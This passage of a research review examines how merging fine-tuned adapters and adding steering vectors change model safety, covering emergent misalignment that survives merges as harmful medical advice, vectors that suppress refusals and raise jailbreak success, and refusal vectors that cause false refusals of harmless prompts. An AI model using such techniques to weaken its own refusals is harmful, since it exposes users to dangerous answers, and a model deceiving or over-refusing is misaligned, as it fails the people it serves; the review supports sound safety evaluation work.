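When Zhou and Rodolà used a harmless partner, the broad misalignment usually faded before the harmful advice in the adapter's own field. For the medical adapter on Qwen at λ = 0.4, 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the harmful medical advice remained. Across all four adapters and seven mixing weights, the harmful advice survived significantly better than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Two other partners on Llama, trained for mathematics and document retrieval, gave the same pattern.

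The gap varied widely. In another test, the partner was a random update with a mixing weight of 0.25. The medical adapter on Qwen kept 38% of its broad effect and 67% of its narrow effect, but the financial adapter kept 87% and 88%.

The threshold model could explain this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full-strength adapter lowers every margin by 3, making 40% of general answers and 80% of medical answers misaligned. As in the earlier example, the margins have a standard deviation of 1. At 60% strength, the rates fall to about 7% and 36%, which are 18% of the original broad effect and 45% of the narrow one. More of the narrow effect remains only because more of the medical answers were well past the threshold at full strength.

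Whatever the cause, a merged model can pass a test of general questions and still give harmful medical advice. If the medical adapter originally gave harmful answers to 80% of medical questions, a merged model that kept 37% of that effect would still do so for about 30%. Zhou and Rodolà warn that the harm can remain after the signal that would have revealed it is gone, so a company needs to test with questions from the adapter's field as well as general ones.

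Both effects might survive if the clinic company stacked the misaligned adapter at full strength instead of averaging it, but Zhou and Rodolà did not test stacking.

### An ability that no merge recovered

Merging might also create a behavior that none of the parts has. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried their oracles on models trained to play a word game called Taboo. These models give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", but never say it. The oracle has to name the word from the model's activations, although its own training included no secret words.

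Zhou and Rodolà merged two oracle adapters for Qwen3 8B, one trained to classify activations and the other to answer questions about a model's instructions. They compared the merges with a joint oracle, which they describe as trained on both tasks. The joint oracle named the secret word 23.7% of the time, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. The merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. After correcting for guessing, the best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification accuracy but only 53% of its accuracy on secret words.

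Their explanation is geometric. A weighted merge of the two adapters has the form

αΔW(classification) + βΔW(questions)

and the best choice of α and β reproduced only 37% of the joint update's squared length. Choosing separate weights for each part of the network raised this to 40%. The remainder of the joint update scored 0% when used alone. Adding it back gradually to the best weighted sum raised accuracy almost in a straight line, from 9.7% to 23.7%.

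The weighted sum plus the whole remainder is the joint oracle, so the result at the end of that line was guaranteed. The large remainder is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because different weight updates can produce the same behavior. A merge could in principle gain the ability without resembling the joint update. The better evidence is that none of the merges came close to the joint oracle's accuracy.

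Even that result may partly reflect different training. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* explains that the public Qwen3 oracles were trained mostly to predict text near an activation. If the joint oracle also had this training, some of its advantage came from a task that neither merged adapter had learned.

Other merges have gained new abilities. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a mathematics adapter and a code adapter on Llama 7B, then tested the merged model on word problems with large numbers, which it could solve by writing a short program. The original model solved 5.9% of the problems, the mathematics adapter 14.2%, the code adapter 8.0% and the merge 21.1%. If each adapter still solved everything the original model did, the two could have solved at most 16.3% between them, so the merge solved about 5% that neither adapter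 could. Prabhakar and colleagues learned a mixing weight for each layer from a small sample of the training data, which worked better than plain averaging.

Merging can also bring back a behavior that one adapter had suppressed. In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) mixed an adapter trained on medical text with one trained to follow instructions. As the medical adapter's weight increased, the model began writing out its reasoning even though the prompt forbade it. Zou reports a 3- to 15-fold increase, but that compares the medical adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of combining them.

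The oracle experiment is therefore evidence about only one ability and a few merging methods. It doesn't establish a general limit, or show that a merge of safe adapters will be safe.

### Merging methods and random deletion

Zhou and Rodolà also kept the adapters fixed and changed the merging method. The table gives the share of each effect that remained at λ = 0.2.

| Method | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
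|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | 55% | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| DARE | 56% | 76% | 43% | 69% |
| TIES | 26% | 50% | 14% | 36% |
| DARE then TIES | 39% | 59% | 33% | 49% |

TIES removed more of both behaviors than linear averaging did. That does not make it safer in general, because it could also remove more of a safety adapter. In the five-adapter merges by Kozodoi and colleagues, however, TIES kept more of the refusals than averaging did, so its effect seems to depend on the adapters involved.

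Zhou and Rodolà deleted values from the misaligned adapters, without merging them, to find out why the broad effect is more fragile. On Qwen, keeping the largest quarter of the values preserved 74% of the broad effect and 86% of the narrow effect, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. They then tried random subsets of several sizes, and the narrow effect survived better than the broad effect in all 30 comparisons. When they kept 60% of the values, roughly 30% of the narrow effect remained on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while the broad effect never exceeded about 10%.

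They conclude that the adapters store the narrow behavior more redundantly, so it can survive the loss of more values. But random deletion also weakens the whole update, which may explain much of the result. Keeping a random half of the values halves the update's size along its original direction, on average, and merging it in equal parts with an unrelated adapter has about the same effect.

The two experiments gave very similar results. On Qwen, keeping a random 75% of the values left 48% of the broad effect, while giving a harmless partner a weight of 0.25 left 51%. Keeping a random half left 1%, as did an equal mix. DARE also deletes values at random but enlarges the rest to compensate, and it did about as well as linear averaging. The broad effect is clearly more fragile, but the deletion experiment does not establish whether redundancy is the reason.

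### Limits of the merging experiments

Matching the sizes of the updates makes partners easier to compare, but a developer merging public adapters would not normally match them. Zhou and Rodolà therefore repeated some merges with the partners at their natural size. With the mathematics adapter, the narrow effect still outlasted the broad one at all five mixing weights tested, but a 10% share of the retrieval adapter was enough to remove both effects.

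The same retrieval adapter had left the usual gap when the size of its update was matched, so that size probably made the difference. A company could get the same benefit from a harmless adapter by luck, but it would have to test the merge to find out, because nothing about a document-retrieval task suggests that its adapter would remove harmful medical advice.

The experiments covered only adapters. Merging whole models also changes parts that these adapters don't change, such as the output layer, and Zhou and Rodolà did not test whether the narrow effect would still last longer in that case. They wrote the financial questions themselves, and recommend treating the medical results as the main evidence.

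All the misalignment rates depend on a language model's judgments. To check these judgments, one person labeled 62 answers and agreed with the model on 90% of them. This supports the model's judgments of the answers it was given, but it can't reveal misbehavior that the eight general questions don't bring out.

### What a single misalignment score hides

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called EMERGE to measure such differences. It scores eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The 3,202 test items come from existing benchmarks, and EMERGE leaves out items on the subject a model was fine-tuned on.

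For each behavior, EMERGE compares the rate r before and after fine-tuning:

(r(after) − r(before)) / (1 − r(before))

A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means every scored answer now shows the behavior. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, giving 104 models, none of which was a merge.

The two newest models changed least. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.079 and Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.001, compared with 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. The gap may have causes other than newer models resisting emergent misalignment. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design in which the adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its high score may reflect weaker skills instead of misalignment.

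Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results are compatible because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion.

All 104 models also answered the eight general questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, the same kind that Zhou and Rodolà used. The single score from these questions correlated strongly with the overall amount of change (rank correlation 0.84) but poorly indicated which behaviors had changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a single score of 0.00, yet EMERGE showed a change of 0.18 in discrimination. A dataset of misaligned answers to mathematics questions also scored 0.00, with a change of 0.31 in deception. Among 1,317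 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

The deception figures need careful interpretation because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the test items before fine-tuning. If a model started at 60%, a change of 0.31 would bring it to about 72%, which is still a substantial increase for a model that appears unchanged on the general questions.

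The 1% that remained after an equal mix with a harmless adapter is a single score of this kind, based on eight general questions. Answers to those questions were almost back to normal, but deception or discrimination could have faded more slowly, as the narrow medical harm did. The clinic company could check this by scoring the original chat model, the medical adapter and the merged model on each behavior separately.

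## What one steering vector does to refusals

The clinic company's third addition is a steering vector for a warmer tone. Several research groups have studied the simplest combination, a single steering vector added to a safety-trained model with no task adapter loaded. They tested vectors unrelated to harmful requests, and many of these vectors changed how often the model refused such requests.

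### Vectors for compliance and for JSON output

Xiong and colleagues tested two vectors that a developer might add for ordinary reasons. The compliance vector is meant to stop a model from declining harmless requests. To build it, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a short refusal and a short helpful reply, then extracted the main direction separating the two kinds of reply in the model's activations. The JSON vector makes a model answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read. It is the average difference in activations between 400 prompts that ask for JSON and the same prompts without that request.

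The compliance vector had a fixed strength of about 1.3 and acted in nine layers. The JSON vector acted in one layer, and its strength c depended on the activation h:

h + cu, where c = z̄ − ⟨h, u⟩

Here u is the JSON direction scaled to length one, and z̄ is the average of ⟨h, u⟩ over prompts that ask for JSON. The formula moves every activation to the position along u that is typical of a JSON request.

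Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 9% to 6% in Llama 2 7B, from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 8B and from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Xiong and colleagues then gave each model the 400 HarmBench requests, first in a static test with plain requests and then with CoP, an automated attack that revises each request based on the model's answers. The table shows attack success rates.

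| Model and test | No vector | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain requests | 0% | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain requests | 2.0% | 38.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 7B, plain requests | 3.3% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CoP attack | 77.0% | 94.3% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, CoP attack | 71.0% | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 7B, CoP attack | 71.0% | 93.5% | 90.3% |

The compliance results are bad but not very surprising. The vector was built to suppress refusals, and its examples included no harmful prompts, so nothing in its construction protected refusals of harmful requests. On Llama 3, the developer would avoid two refusals per hundred harmless prompts but get about 36 more harmful answers per hundred harmful prompts.

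The JSON results are more worrying, because a developer who only wants a different output format has no obvious reason to retest refusals. They are also less consistent. On SorryBench, another set of harmful prompts, the JSON vector lowered refusals by 2 to 15 percentage points according to one automated judge and by 3 to 5 points according to another. The two judges' results differed widely even for Llama 3 without a vector, with refusal rates of 25% and 86%.

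Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found a similar effect with a vector for shorter answers. They tested it on Qwen2.5 7B with plain requests and six kinds of attack. The attack success rate rose from 24.5% to 32.5% on average, with a rise of 26 points for one attack and a fall of 21 for another.

Xiong and colleagues call steering a "force multiplier" for attacks, which overstates their results in one respect. Treating the attack as the second part of a combination gives an interaction with the compliance vector of 1 point on Llama 2, 0 on Gemma and −26 on Llama 3. The vector therefore added no more than about as many harmful answers under attack as it did on plain requests. However, the attack already succeeded so often that there was little room for more. Llama 2 without the vector resisted 23% of the attacks, and with the vector it resisted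 only 6%. (The paper also mentions success rates of up to 99%, but the highest in its tables is 94.25%.)

### Two explanations

Xiong and colleagues' first explanation is that steering changes the opening words of an answer. Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, so a vector that makes a refusal opening less likely can change everything after it. To test this, Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token of 125 harmful answers. The KL divergence was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly leveled off. This would explain how a formatting vector can affect safety, since making an answer start with a curly bracket prevents it from opening with a refusal such as "I cannot".

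The measurement shows where the predictions changed but not what they changed to, so a vector that only changed the wording of refusals could produce the same early peak. Xiong and colleagues also include a few answers in which a helpful or JSON opening replaced a refusal, but these are selected examples.

Their other explanation is that steering makes harmful prompts look harmless to the model, which in the threshold model means the vector lowers the harmfulness score. They plotted activations from layer 30 of Llama 3 8B using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a flat plane. A straight line separated most harmful prompts from the harmless ones. After steering, 60.8% of harmful prompts fell on the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector.

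These percentages are weak evidence. t-SNE is designed to keep neighboring points together but distorts distances and directions, so a straight line on the plot need not match any boundary that the model uses. The percentages also don't track the attack success rate, which was 38.5% with one vector and 20% with the other, even though nearly the same share of prompts crossed the line with both. Xiong and colleagues describe the line as only illustrative. A better test would compute the shift α⟨w, v⟩ from the full activations, using the linear classifiers they had already trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

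The two explanations are compatible. If the model represents a harmful prompt as less harmful, it is less likely to begin its answer with a refusal.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues looked for a predictor that would tell developers which vectors are dangerous before they run a safety test. They studied six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and built nine vectors using Panickssery and colleagues' method, for traits such as sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They applied each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave the models 100 harmful requests, both plain and inside two fixed jailbreak templates.

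Depending on the vector, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50. The changes were usually below 15 points on plain requests and often above 30 with a template. The trait did not reliably predict the effect. The sycophancy and openness vectors generally made the models less safe, as one might expect, but the vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. None of the nine vectors was for warmth. The closest are probably openness and sycophancy, so the clinic company has some reason for concern.

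A better predictor was the cosine similarity between the vector v and the refusal direction r. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how much the attack success rate (ASR) changed per unit of strength, then fitted a straight line across the nine vectors:

slope = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r) + ε

The equation models a vector's effect on safety as a constant, plus γ₁ times the vector's overlap with the refusal direction, plus an error. A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing against refusal raise the attack success rate. The table gives γ₁ and R², the share of the variation between vectors that the equation explains.

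| Model | γ₁, plain | R², plain | γ₁, template 1 | R², template 1 | γ₁, template 2 | R², template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −22 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.02 | −32 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | −18 | 0.90 | −37 | 0.87 | −54 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | −52 | 0.85 | −82 | 0.87 | −39 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −27 | 0.92 | −125 | 0.85 | −66 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −20 | 0.61 | −181 | 0.91 | −154 | 0.98 |
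| Qwen2.5 32B | −29 | 0.84 | −193 | 0.88 | −242 | 0.91 |

With template 1, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in five models and almost none in the smallest. The smallest model is probably not a real exception, because the vectors changed its attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average with that template, which left little variation to explain. The line also fitted much better in the other two tests.

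The size of γ₁ depends on the type of prompt. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a cosine lower by 0.1 predicts about 19 more points of attack success per unit of strength with template 1, but only 3 more on plain requests. Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more sensitive to overlap holds only for the templates, since γ₁ was about the same in all four Qwen models on plain requests.

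Each line is based on only nine vectors. The slope also compares only the two extreme strengths, so it can miss a vector that weakens refusals in both directions. Li and Kasneci found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over three vectors, the success rate of one jailbreak template rose by 13.8 points at strength 1.5 and by 19.0 points at −1.5. The formula would give a slope of −1.7, which would wrongly suggest that the vectors made the model slightly safer.

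Vectors that point toward refusal can cause problems too. In the Qwen models, Li and colleagues found that one such vector, for opposing LGBTQ rights, lowered the attack success rate but sharply raised the false refusal rate. A self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, raised the attack success rate and lowered the false refusal rate. A tone vector that seems to make an assistant safer may therefore make it refuse more requests of every kind.

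In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), adding a refusal direction strong enough to block jailbreaks also made Qwen3 8B decline 21% of harmless prompts and Qwen3 1.7B decline 56%. Both models had received extra training against jailbreaks, so ordinary versions might respond differently.

### When a refusal vector weakens refusals

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from 20 pairs of examples to strengthen refusals, but the vectors weakened them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 78% to between 36% and 44% in Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the layer, and from 62% to between 24% and 52% in Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors had a cosine of only 0.01 to 0.20 with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, so based on overlap alone we would expect little change or a small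 increase in refusals.

They attribute the failure to a few "sharp" directions, in which a tiny change to the vector causes a large and erratic change in the model's next word. To find them, they calculated the second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to the steering vector and took the 15 directions of greatest curvature, e₁ to e₁₅. They then subtracted the vector's components along those directions:

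v′ = v − Σ ⟨eᵢ, v⟩eᵢ

This removed only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, but the refusal rate rose to 88–98% in Qwen and 74–76% in Llama.

Some of the original drop in refusals may have come from incoherent text rather than harmful answers. Azizi and colleagues counted refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases, which incoherent text doesn't contain. When they used the sharp part of the vector alone at a strength of 5, the model produced mostly incoherent text.

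Removing sharp directions makes a steering vector more effective, whether it increases refusals or suppresses them. When Azizi and colleagues reversed the refusal vector to suppress refusals, Qwen failed to refuse 68% of harmful requests with the original vector and 80% with the sharp directions removed. A developer who removed them from a compliance vector might therefore end up with a less safe model.

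*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a randomly chosen feature brought refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts close to zero, apparently by disrupting the model's behavior in general. The same kind of disruption may explain part of the JSON result. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random directions weakened safety, but their own tables include no random vector of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the JSON direction and how much would come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

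### Removing the refusal component

If part of a vector points against refusal, the obvious repair is to subtract that part. With r scaled to length one, the repaired vector is

v′ = v − ⟨v, r⟩r

Li and colleagues did this for all nine vectors. The average change in attack success rate shrank by 10.9% in the smallest Qwen model and 24.6% in Llama 2, with the other models in between. In Qwen2.5 14B with template 1, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. These averages count rises and falls alike, so some of the reduction comes from vectors that had been making the model safer.

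In the same test, overlap with r explained 91% of the variation between vectors, yet removing the overlap eliminated only 16% of the effect. If the component along r did all the damage, removing it should have eliminated nearly all of the effect. A likely explanation is that r is one of several directions that control refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and that a vector pointing against r tends to point against the others too. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may turn what remains of the vector back into movement along r. Either way, overlap with r is more useful for identifying risky vectors than for fixing them.

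Li and Kasneci therefore use an optimizer to search, for each vector, for a direction whose removal makes the model refuse harmful requests as often as possible. The repaired vector must keep nearly the same effect on the trait it was built for and must not increase refusals of harmless prompts.

The researchers tested steering vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) with plain requests, three templates used in the search, and three automated attacks not used in the search. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the highest rate for any vector and test in parentheses.

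| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

On average for each model, the repaired vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, false refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's. The limits in the search kept false refusals low. For one vector on Llama, false refusals were 1.8 points below the unsteered model's with both limits, 13.2 points above it without the limit on false refusals, and 50.4 points above it without either limit.

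This repair is the most successful so far, but each vector needs its own search. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for three vectors and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, the average attack success rate was still 4.7 points above the unsteered model's, down from 10.6 before the repair. A search for that vector alone brought the rate to 5.5 points below the unsteered model's. One search takes only about 90 minutes on a single GPU for a model of this size.

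They also ran each search on an ordinary chat model and tested each repaired vector alone. The clinic company's medical adapter changes the activations that the vector acts on, so it could change which direction needs removing. The company would have to run the search with both adapters loaded, and again whenever it replaced either one.

### Building vectors with safety examples

Another option is to include safety in the vector from the start. Xiong and colleagues built a second compliance vector, STEER-BIND, from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful replies and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They tested it only on Llama 3 8B.

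| Llama 3 8B | Plain requests | CoP attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 4% | 73% | 2% |
| Compliance vector | 36% | 93% | 0% |
| STEER-BIND | 5% | 76% | 1% |

On plain requests, the safety examples prevented almost all of the damage. Under attack, the 17-point gain from STEER-BIND is uncertain because the same compliance vector had a rate of 81% in the main experiment and 93% here. It is also unclear whether the new vector still works as intended, since it reduced refusals of harmless prompts by only one in a hundred.

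A larger study suggests that safety examples protect mainly against plain requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) compared five ways of steering a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts. Four included harmful prompts paired with refusals among their examples, as STEER-BIND does. The fifth took a direction for false refusals, subtracted its overlap with a direction for justified refusals, and removed the remainder from the model's activations.

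Each method was tested on 100 harmful requests, first alone and then combined with 25 fixed jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful, with ranges across the five methods.

| Model | Plain, unsteered | Plain, steered | Jailbreak, unsteered | Jailbreak, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 2% to 13% | 45% | 64% to 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 7% to 15% | 40% | 45% to 58% |
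| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 4% to 13% | 8% | 16% to 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8% | 4% | 40% | 50% to 56% |

On plain requests, most of the steered models were about as safe as before, and some were safer. With jailbreak prompts, every method made every model less safe, by 5 to 30 points. The smallest drop in safety came from a method that also cut Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test by 29 points. A company that tested only plain requests would have noticed the damage from Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector but missed most of the damage from these methods.

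Goyal and Daumé explain this with activations from Qwen, where harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt attached lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that pushes harmless-looking prompts toward compliance will push disguised harmful ones the same way, no matter how many plain refusals its examples include. This evidence also comes from a two-dimensional plot, here of principal components, which distort less than t-SNE but still leave out most of the activation.

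Adding jailbreak prompts to the examples might help, though Goyal and Daumé doubt that the protection would extend to new attacks. Li and Kasneci's results are more encouraging, because their repair used three templates and also worked against three attacks that weren't used to build it. But none of their vectors was meant to reduce refusals, and it is probably harder to separate the harmful effect from the intended one in such a vector than in one meant to make answers concise.

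### Newer models

The main experiments on harmless vectors all used models released between July 2023 and September 2024, and none had more than 32 billion parameters. Tests on newer models are few and small.

Xiong and colleagues tested their compliance vector on gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, using 50 harmful requests. The vector raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6% (three harmful answers) on plain requests and from 62% to 84% under the CoP attack. The increase on plain requests is much smaller than in the older models, but the increase under attack is as large as in any of them.

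The refusal direction may also control refusals less reliably in newer models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* found a strength at which a single direction could switch refusals of jailbreaks on and off in the two Qwen3 models, but not in Gemma 4 E4B or gpt-oss-20b. In gpt-oss-20b, adding the direction at a strength of 400 produced refusals only about half the time. The search over strengths was brief, so a better setting may exist.

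Steering can still stop newer models from refusing harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives examples from Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 3 12B in which the steered models answered harmful requests that the unsteered models generally refused. But the vectors were built to cause misalignment, and selected examples cannot show how often a harmless vector would have the same effect.

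Xiong and colleagues could not test the JSON vector on gpt-oss-20b because the software they used did not support the model. The evidence that a formatting vector can weaken refusals therefore still comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

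## What happens when several steering vectors are added

The clinic company might want its assistant to be brief as well as warm, which would take a second steering vector. It would then have to test separately whether both traits still appear in the answers and whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Most research on combining steering vectors measures only the traits.

### How vectors cancel, reinforce and dominate each other

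When a developer adds several vectors at one layer, the activation h becomes

h + Σ αᵢvᵢ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Later layers receive only the total, so the effect on each trait depends on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. Ghasemi and colleagues measured these angles for five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" partly opposed each other (cosine −0.45), while those for "casual" and "empathetic" overlapped (cosine 0.46).

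The table applies these cosines to invented two-dimensional vectors. The push on a trait is how far the sum extends along that trait's direction. A vector of length 1 used alone gives its trait a push of 1.

| Case | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Sum | Push on trait 1 | Push on trait 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine −0.45 | (1, 0) | (−0.45, 0.89) | (0.55, 0.89) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Right angles | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
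| Cosine 0.46 | (1, 0) | (0.46, 0.89) | (1.46, 0.89) | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Cosine −0.45, vector 1 longer | (2.8, 0) | (−0.45, 0.89) | (2.35, 0.89) | 2.35 | −0.26 |

In the first row, each vector cancels 45% of the other's push. A developer could restore both pushes to 1 by raising each vector's strength to 1.82. The total change to the activation would have a length of 1.91, compared with 1.41 for vectors at right angles, and larger changes are more likely to make the text incoherent.

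In the last row, the longer vector reverses the shorter one's effect. The length ratio of 2.8 is the largest that Ghasemi and colleagues highlight for a group of personality vectors in one early layer, so the row combines two separate measurements. In a middle layer the ratio was only 1.4, and the longest vector differed from layer to layer. Scaling every vector to the same length stops longer vectors from dominating in this way, but it doesn't prevent the cancellation in the first row.

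The same arithmetic applies along the refusal direction. Li and colleagues found that a single vector's overlap with this direction predicts its effect on attack success. When vectors are added, their overlaps add too. Suppose the warm and brief vectors each have an overlap of −0.4 with the refusal direction. Their sum has an overlap of −0.8, even if the two vectors oppose each other so much that each trait keeps only about half its strength. Weak traits therefore don't show that refusals are intact.

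Averaging the vectors doesn't solve this because any component they share stays at full strength, as with the two misaligned adapters. In the example, the average still has a component of −0.4 along the refusal direction, the same as each vector alone.

Repairing each vector separately may not be enough either. If Li and Kasneci's search removes d₁ from v₁ and d₂ from v₂, the repaired v₁ can still have a component along d₂. But the sum of the vectors added at one layer is a single vector, so the company could run the search on the sum.

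### Pairs of writing-style vectors

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyme or emojis, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first tuned each vector alone, choosing the layer (16 or 20) and strength that expressed the trait most while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

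They then combined the vectors in pairs, using five methods. A language model scored each trait and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points lower the average trait score was than when steering for one trait at a time.

| Method | Qwen, fall in trait score | Qwen, coherence | Llama, fall in trait score | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned strengths, overlap removed | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
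| Tuned strengths, separate layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned strengths, averaged | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, averaged at layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, averaged at layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The falls range from about 22% to 52% of the single-trait scores. Subbiah and colleagues describe the fall as at least 15%, but their figures are points on the scale. One trait also often dominated. With tuned strengths averaged on Llama, for example, the two traits scored 61.9 and 42.8.

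Adding the vectors at separate layers kept the traits most evenly balanced, within 5 points of each other on both models, but the text was often incoherent. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that separate layers amplify both effects, while a shared layer lets the model balance them. But the strengths also differed, since averaging two vectors of equal length added each at a strength of about 1, while the search for tuned strengths went up to 5.5. Tuning had already pushed each vector close to the point where coherence suffers, so adding two at those strengths could easily go past it.

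The methods are also harder to compare than the table makes them look. The first three differed only when both vectors had been tuned for the same layer. Otherwise, all three applied each vector at its own layer.

With four vectors, most methods produced text that showed the traits weakly or not at all. Text from the equal-length averages became more coherent as vectors were added, probably because each vector's share of the average shrank. The study did not measure refusals.

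### Vectors that combined more reliably

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had more success combining a vector for the language of the answer, one for conciseness and one that weakens refusals. They used four Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They scaled each vector to length one, then chose its layer and strength by testing it alone. Language worked best in an early layer and conciseness in a middle one.

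Their score was the harmonic mean of success on each attribute and the relevance of the answer, so it was low if any one part was low. They compared steering with asking for the same attributes in the prompt.

Adding the vectors for language and weakened refusals worked better than the prompt on average in all four models. Adding the vectors for language and conciseness generally worked worse than the prompt, and the results varied more between languages. Adding all three vectors again worked better than the prompt, but the results varied even more.

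Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine better when they are nearly at right angles. The language vectors had a cosine close to zero with the refusal-weakening vector throughout the models, but overlapped slightly with the conciseness vector in later layers. In Qwen2.5 32B, adding the refusal-weakening vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped with it most in the later layers.

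Another possible explanation is the prompts. A safety-trained model readily follows a request to be brief, but the models often refused when the prompt asked them to answer harmful requests. Prompting was therefore a much weaker alternative to steering in the combinations that included weakened refusals. The overlap between language and conciseness was also slight and appeared in later layers than those where the vectors were added, so it may not have caused the poorer results.

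The successful combination is bad for safety because a vector that weakens refusals can keep its effect when a developer adds an unrelated vector. Vectors at right angles to each other keep their harmful effects as well as their useful ones. The study tested the language and conciseness vectors only on harmless prompts, so it does not show whether two harmless vectors can weaken refusals together.

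### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Subbiah and colleagues compared each pair of vectors with the same vectors used alone, while Kang and colleagues compared their combinations with prompts. A combination can produce each trait a quarter less strongly than a single vector does and still outperform a prompt, so both sets of results could be true of the same vectors.

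The attributes also differed. Many writing styles affect the same word choices, so a model can hardly write a rhyming screenplay in short, punchy sentences without weakening at least one of those styles. By contrast, the language of an answer has little to do with whether the model refuses. Kang and colleagues also tested three attributes that all worked well alone, while some of the 36 style vectors had little effect even alone.

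Strength probably mattered too. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so their strengths are roughly comparable. Kang and colleagues added a conciseness vector of length 6 at layer 14. In the other study, which added vectors at layer 16, the equal-length average gave each vector a length of about 2, and the tuned strengths could reach about 11. The equal-length average expressed the traits weakly and the tuned strengths often produced incoherent text, so Kang and colleagues may have been working in a useful range between them.

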